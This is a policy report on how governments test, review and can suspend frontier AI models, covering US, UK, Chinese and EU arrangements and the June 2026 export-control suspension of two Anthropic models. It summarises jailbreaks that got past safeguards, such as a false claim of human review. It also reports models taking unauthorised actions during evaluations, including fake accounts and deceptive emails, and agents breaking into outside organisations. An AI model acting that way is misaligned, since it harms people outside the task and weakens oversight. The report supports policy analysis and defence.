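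Closer access shortens the delay. METR finished its November assessment on 29 October and published its conclusion, which was about October, a week later. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than testing one model when it goes on sale. It had tried this in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

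A fixed schedule can miss an important change between reviews. The FRONTIER Act's duty to withdraw a favourable finding that no longer holds would help, but only if the assessor learns of the change. Release dates are a poor trigger for reviewing models that a company uses internally first. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on the date most employees gained access to each model, and a law could require a new review from that date.

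## Government testing before a model is released

In a pre-release review, government testers examine a model before the public can use it, while the developer can still fix a flaw or hold the model back. Auditors and embedded assessors mostly examine what a company has already done. Britain and the United States rely on agreements with developers for pre-release testing, while China requires an assessment before a chatbot opens to the public. A bill in Congress would require testing by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency.

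| Arrangement | Who tests | Main dangers | Time allowed | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Commerce Department centre | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | No fixed limit | Developer decides |
| UK AISI | British government institute | Hacking, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control | No fixed limit | Developer decides |
| June 2026 order and August framework | Officials from several agencies | Hacking | Up to 30 days | No stated consequence |
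| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
| China's registration system | The developer, then internet regulators | Mainly illegal or politically sensitive content | Months in practice | No public launch |

### What the testing institutes have changed

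Unlike paying customers, government testers can get a version of a model without safeguards, which lets them see what the model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. They ask this version technical questions and give it hacking exercises, then try jailbreaks on the ordinary version to see how well the protections hold.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart ran their first joint test on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later.

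Tests in 2025 had clearer effects. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to the company's account that September, the testers found that a false claim of human review could get a harmful request past the classifiers. They also found a jailbreak that disguised whole conversations, which led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard instead of fixing only that flaw.

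OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI then attacked the released product and found two flaws that could let an intruder take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but customers had already been using the product. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes that work as a continuing programme rather than a check before one launch. OpenAI said the work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to changes in its products and classifiers.

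UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. For biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The developers' own work probably explains much of that improvement, so it doesn't measure the effect of government testing.

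These cases show that government testers can find flaws that a company's own staff missed, but neither institute has announced a result that stopped a release. OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the request of White House offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Newer American cases are harder to study because CAISI no longer publishes its research. Hsiao (2026) wrote in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told the centre to stop. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press story in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

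### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign a similar order, citing concern about slowing innovation. That draft allowed the government 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30.

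Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced hacking abilities, including the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The decision does not depend on the statutory definitions of a frontier model, which are based on training compute.

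The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it chooses with officials. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, strengthen their defences early. The order does not set the time between the partners' access and a public launch.

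The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. It gives officials no power to delay a model and does not require problems to be fixed. It states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Its benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but posed no threat to computer networks would not qualify.

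The order sets no penalty for refusing to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner goes further. He argues that the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order made the programme voluntary in name only. This is a fair account of the pressure on companies, but the order does not give them the procedure, deadline and right to appeal to a court that a licensing law would.

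### The August framework and Astra

Officials presented the framework to leading companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the industry has been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September.

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed that day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are close to release. The government would keep them in high-security environments, log their use in detail, including who uses them, and limit employees' access during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

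The framework appears likely to exclude companies with less advanced systems. Semafor cites a Politico report that lower-cost AI software is exempt. This exemption would let a small number of testers concentrate on models with new abilities. But a "state of the art" standard has the same weakness as a moving compute threshold, because a model with dangerous hacking skills could escape review once more advanced models exist.

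The framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion covers American developers, who might have cooperated with testing. A voluntary American programme would have had little influence on Chinese developers, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

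Some smaller developers are unhappy for a different reason. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

OpenAI's Astra is the best-known model to go through the process. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety plan. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the plan required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI told the administration about the delay and later submitted the model for review. By 3 September chief executive Sam Altman was calling the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI had released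 the model by 9 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced hacking functions.

It is impossible to tell how much the government contributed to any of this. OpenAI's own tests and plan caused the slowdown. CBS News noted that neither the administration nor the companies must publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. An executive's praise is also weak evidence, since a developer would be just as pleased with a review that required nothing of it.

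### The case for and against secrecy

On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argued that the public cannot hold officials to rules it has not seen, that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs it to write good legislation. The signatories ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

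The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The argument for keeping the tests confidential is based on what they measure. Semafor's columnist suggested that the programme's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in attack and defence, which any state would want to keep private. A detailed benchmark could also show an adversary which kinds of attack American officials fear most. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train on them. In FedScoop's coverage of the DualChem chemistry benchmark, Scale AI's policy chief said the questions had to be ones that no model had seen.

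These are good reasons to keep the questions, the scores and newly discovered software flaws secret, but not to hide which kinds of company the framework covers, how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a developer can dispute a finding. The coalition accepts in its letter that the government may need to withhold some parts, so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. The Semafor column also argued that there is not yet much to hide because the science is so immature, in which case publishing the procedure would do little harm.

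Secrecy is hardest to justify in the choice of trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable. Conner points out that, without published rules, an administration could give one political party early access and refuse the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the standards institute that houses CAISI publish criteria for choosing partners. The paper also argues that, because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money.

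### Compulsory review under the American AI Security Act

Support for compulsory testing crosses party lines. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked the White House to require an executive review of the most powerful models before release (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the June order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

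On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do the same before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

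The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which makes the review close to a licence. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an overloaded agency would approve models by default. The rule would also need to define when the 30 days begin. In American merger review, the waiting period begins only when the companies have filed complete information. Without a similar rule, a developer could use up the 30 days by answering questions slowly.

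If four developers each released three covered models a year, and every review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have about two reviews under way at any time. If each developer's monthly updates counted as substantial modifications, it would have about eight. The workload could therefore depend more on how the regulations define a substantial modification than on the number of companies.

The choice of the NSA is also contested. The agency has deep expertise in hacking and staff with security clearances, which Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack. Biological and chemical weapons are further from its usual work, so it would need help from other agencies. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

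### China's registration system

China has required a form of pre-release assessment since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

A developer first tests its own service. A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and infringement of others' rights. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, review a sample of at least 1,000 answers by hand and find at least 90% of them acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of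 those it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

The developer then sends its assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there run their own checks before the national office decides. A company that fails has to change its service and try again. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed the second time, after a process that took months.

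The regulator reported 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Products that only connect to a registered model go through a lighter local procedure, which 105 had completed by the end of 2024. The regulator also enforces its rules after launch. In June 2025 it said the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke them.

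The requirement delayed some launches. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, when the government granted the first approvals. The approval process has also made political censorship a condition of launch, and companies have a reason to block more than the rules require. Developers such as DeepSeek still built models nearly as capable as the leading American ones. Compulsory testing can therefore coexist with rapid progress, at least when companies can prepare for a fairly predictable test of a chatbot's answers.

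China's testing is weaker evidence about testing for catastrophic risk, because its standard mostly covers what a chatbot says, not whether an agent can hack into a bank. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An American law could still borrow some of the procedure, especially publishing the pass marks while changing the test questions.

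### Delay, leaks and models that never reach the public

A month's delay costs a developer sales and may let a competitor release first. It also delays the benefits to defenders, who can use the model's hacking skill to repair their systems. Giving trusted partners early access reduces the harm to defenders. A developer can lose less time by running its own final tests during the government's review, although the government's request for nearly finished models leaves less time for overlap. The reported limits on employees' access could deter developers more than the delay. If Nolan is right that the limits apply to the company's own staff, a developer that used its best model for research would lose much of that use for up to 30 days.

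Giving testers a copy of a model also creates another place it could be stolen from, and a version without safeguards would be particularly valuable to a thief. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to disrupt computers in about 150 countries, including at British hospitals. Testers can lower the risk by using the model on the developer's servers instead of receiving its weights, though the developer might then be able to watch the tests.

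Testing can also do harm. Nolan reported that during UK AISI evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake accounts on the software-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring, which any agency that runs compulsory testing would need from the start.

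Release tests don't cover models that a company never releases, or the months of testing and internal use before a launch, when incidents like the Hugging Face break-in can occur. The August framework lets a company wait until a model is nearly ready for sale, and the American AI Security Act would require a review only before release or a modified deployment.

While a model remains inside a company, the company still sets most of the checks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before staff could use it, along with monitoring of everything the model did. In December, six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would keep models from entering systems unexpectedly, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Congress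 could require a review to begin when a developer first puts a covered model to wide internal use. Testers would start earlier, but they would have to return before launch because the released model may behave differently from the one they first tested.

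## Powers to order a model stopped

Government testers in Britain and the United States can find that a model is dangerous, but they cannot take it off the market. The European Union has had that power since August 2026, though it has so far used only milder powers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, while Anthropic's draft bill would reserve it for a federal judge.

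### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could act before anyone is harmed. The bill does not define "impending" in days or weeks, which leaves the Secretary to decide how close a danger must be. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold.

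An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid Cedar, the fictional laboratory in the bill's top tier, from offering hacking functions to unverified customers but let the rest of its service keep running. An order could also halt training or stop Cedar's own staff from using a model.

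The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. Before making a formal finding, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods for one. This condition gives the department a reason not to publish any.

### Challenging an order

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Cedar would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would take effect when Cedar received it and last at most 45 days. After that, the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

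Cedar would have 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If Cedar asked on day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. If it asked on day 1, the decision would be due by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse no more than a week later.

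At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, so the burden may be fairly low. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Cedar might get its model back sooner by repairing the fault, because every order must state the conditions for lifting it and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

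A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could therefore be offline for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the suspension again.

Cedar could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge would check whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence, not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

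No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never consider whether it had been justified. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. That exception might not cover a company that thought a particular order was punishment for its political views.

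Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary fine. A company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days would risk a $450 million fine, and anyone who wilfully broke it could face up to 10 years in prison.

### A judge or an agency

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and described in October, sets a similar threshold of deaths and damage, but Baker Botts notes that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, even if Commerce officials were sure of the danger, they would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to stop the model.

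American law has precedents for both designs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to go to federal court to act against an imminently hazardous product. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft on its own authority, and it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals when the company released its policy framework in June. The aviation comparison supports letting an agency order a model stopped without going to court first.

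The main argument for a judge is independence, since a judge does not answer to the president. A judge would also hear the company's evidence before the company lost its customers. An agency should be faster and know more about the technology, but its speed advantage may be small because federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. An order granted without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. Congress could borrow that limit by letting the Secretary stop a model at once but requiring a judge's approval within two weeks. This would keep most of the speed and prevent a 45-day suspension without court review.

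A rival bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident outside structured testing. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct by a model that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its actions from a monitor. The company could petition the department within 48 hours, and the petition would fail if officials did not answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no end date for an order. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it requires officials to verify that a company has obeyed an order.

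### What the EU can already do

The EU's AI Office can use its powers in stages. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, then evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough. It may open a structured dialogue with the provider before asking it to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Lawfare, the Commission can make any promises the provider offers in that dialogue legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

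The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing to supply information. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, an amount that a company breaking a FRONTIER Act order could owe after 30 days.

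The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set that asked developers about security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring, and another that went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office sent requests to the two companies after their agents broke into outside organisations, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on providers' results.

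| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| What they must find | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of similar scale from three listed causes | An incident that has already happened | Broken duties or a serious systemic risk |
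| Before the company has its say | Model can already be offline | Model normally stays online | Model can already be offline | Model normally stays online |
| Position in December 2026 | Bill, under revision | Draft, under revision | Bill | In force; only requests for information known |

### One reported jailbreak under each system

Suppose Cedar has been selling access to a new model for a month when an outside tester reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on software that hospitals use. Cedar replies that older, weaker models do the same. Anthropic made the same argument over the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The best way to check Cedar's claim would be to give all the models the same 20 attack tasks with their safeguards bypassed. Cedar has a strong defence if its model completes 17 and the best weaker one completes 16, but the defence fails if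 the weaker model completes only 4.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would first have to show that the case meets the definition of catastrophic risk. A person is directing the attacks, so the category for cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight does not apply. The Secretary would probably argue that the model helps develop a "cyber weapon", which the bill does not define, and that its help is "not publicly available".

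Cedar would argue that anything a public model offers is publicly available. The Secretary could point to a separate clause that exempts information only if people can find it in a source other than a foundation model. That clause suggests that a company should not be able to excuse its chatbot's answers by showing that another chatbot gives the same ones. The bill does not settle which reading is correct.

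The model could be offline during this argument. Cedar would probably avoid an order by blocking the jailbreak during the notice period. But if the Secretary acted without notice, Cedar might wait until day 40 for the hearing to clear it, even with a result of 17 to 16.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale until Commerce persuaded the judge. With a result of 17 to 16, it would probably remain on sale. Even 17 to 4 might not be enough to stop sales, because Commerce would also have to show that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of deaths or damage above the threshold.

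The EU's AI Office would not have to prove that a disaster was close. Providers of the most advanced models must address cyber offence, among other dangers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office would ask for Cedar's tests and perhaps run its own. Cedar could still use the comparison, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Cedar would probably strengthen its safeguards after weeks or months and keep the model on sale throughout.

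The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because no incident has happened yet.

### Downloaded weights and late evidence

If Cedar had published the model's weights, none of these powers could retrieve the copies. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A website that kept offering the file after receiving notice might be bound, so the Secretary could perhaps close the main download pages. By default the order also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would not bind someone running any of these models independently.

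For an open-weight model, the order would have to come before publication. The bill allows this because the Secretary can restrict a model still in development. But the Secretary would need to know about the danger in time, and the White House's testing framework excludes open-weight models.

Evidence can come late for hosted models too. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach 54 days after its agent broke in, so officials could not have acted sooner without another source. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government could learn of many events but act only on large ones. To act after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the Secretary would have to argue that it revealed an impending catastrophe, even though the actual damage was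 small. Licensed auditors would have to refer imminent dangers, but they would review only the largest developers.

A high threshold makes sense for a complete shutdown, which can harm customers who depend on the model, but less sense for a modest order, such as one requiring closer monitoring of an agent that has already broken into another company. Congress could keep the present threshold for suspensions and let the Secretary order limited measures on weaker evidence.

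### Political misuse

The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and the government has already used broad powers against a company it was in dispute with. Raul (2026) argues in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the Pentagon did this when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though he also signed a court brief supporting the company.

The FRONTIER Act would make misuse of stop orders easier to detect. After the June suspension, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that the government could halt a model under criteria the public had never seen. Section 8 of the act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders.

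Selective enforcement is harder to prevent. The Secretary might stop one company's model and leave a rival's equally capable model alone. Courts reviewing agency decisions can ask why officials treated similar cases differently, so a comparison like Cedar's could also be evidence of bias. But Cedar could not take that evidence to a judge until the Secretary issued a final order.

### Export orders and the "exclusive means" clause

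Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a limit unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue over an order that broke this rule. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider when it lifted the June export controls, so the rule would matter in practice.

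The clause would probably not bar an export order issued for a different reason. One purpose of the export-control statute, as published on the government's legal archive govinfo, is to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons, whether inside or outside the United States. An order that kept a model from a rival country's laboratories to preserve an American lead would serve that purpose and would not depend on an imminent disaster.

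It is less clear whether the clause covers an order motivated by fear of AI-driven cyberattacks. The clause applies to action taken even "in substantial part" on catastrophic-risk grounds, so officials could not avoid it just by citing national security. But the developer would have to show the order's real grounds. Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that the government had still given no official explanation six days after the June order.

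The clause also applies only when the feared risk is both imminent and catastrophic. Officials worried about attacks costing $200 million could truthfully say they saw no such risk, then use export controls without section 8's hearing or time limits. The clause would therefore restrain the government most when it had the strongest safety reasons to act. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any order that restricts a model because of what it can do, while leaving export law to govern which foreign users may have the model.

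Anthropic's draft would prohibit any other department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, CNA reported. The company has an interest in such a rule because it lost two models to an export order. But a ban on "suspending" a model might not cover an order that only excludes foreign users. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it could apply to such an order if the order were based on catastrophic risk.

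## Export controls on a model: the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department could already restrict a model through export controls before Congress drafted any stop-order bill. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence to export civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses.

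Under the bureau's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a Texas chip company shows controlled designs to an Iranian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Iran. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens or permanent residents, so the company could show the same designs to a colleague with a green card.

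The bureau can impose a control by publishing a rule or by writing privately to tell one company that particular exports now need a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately. The bureau has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

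### The earlier control on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mainly concerned chips, was the first attempt to put AI models on the control list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send those weights to any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would usually have refused one for countries outside a short list of allies.

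The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model. If the largest open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could have exported the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. The bureau believed that no existing model was large enough to need a licence.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, this only stopped enforcement, and the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Even if revived, the rule would have been a poor fit for Fable 5, because customers of a hosted model never receive its weights.

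### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

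The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as their requests arrived, so it switched both models off for everybody within hours. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, took part in the later talks with Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed mostly in the background. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

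A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials knew who would be using it.

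On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In mid-July, Anthropic was still supplying Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions.

### What the jailbreak showed

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

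*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the technique gave users a working "cyber weapon", and that officials reluctantly turned to export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. After studying Amazon's report for two weeks, it published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku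 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government has published nothing to contradict it. Amazon's warning also deserves weight, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little commercial reason to exaggerate. The comparison covers only what Amazon reported, so it doesn't rule out that someone could have taken the technique further.

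Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic's and Kessler's accounts can both be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap, and CAISI may have reached its view after the letter. CAISI has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot tell what its testers told Lutnick before he signed the letter.

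### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June described what the government received in broad terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own announcement sets out four more detailed commitments:

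- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
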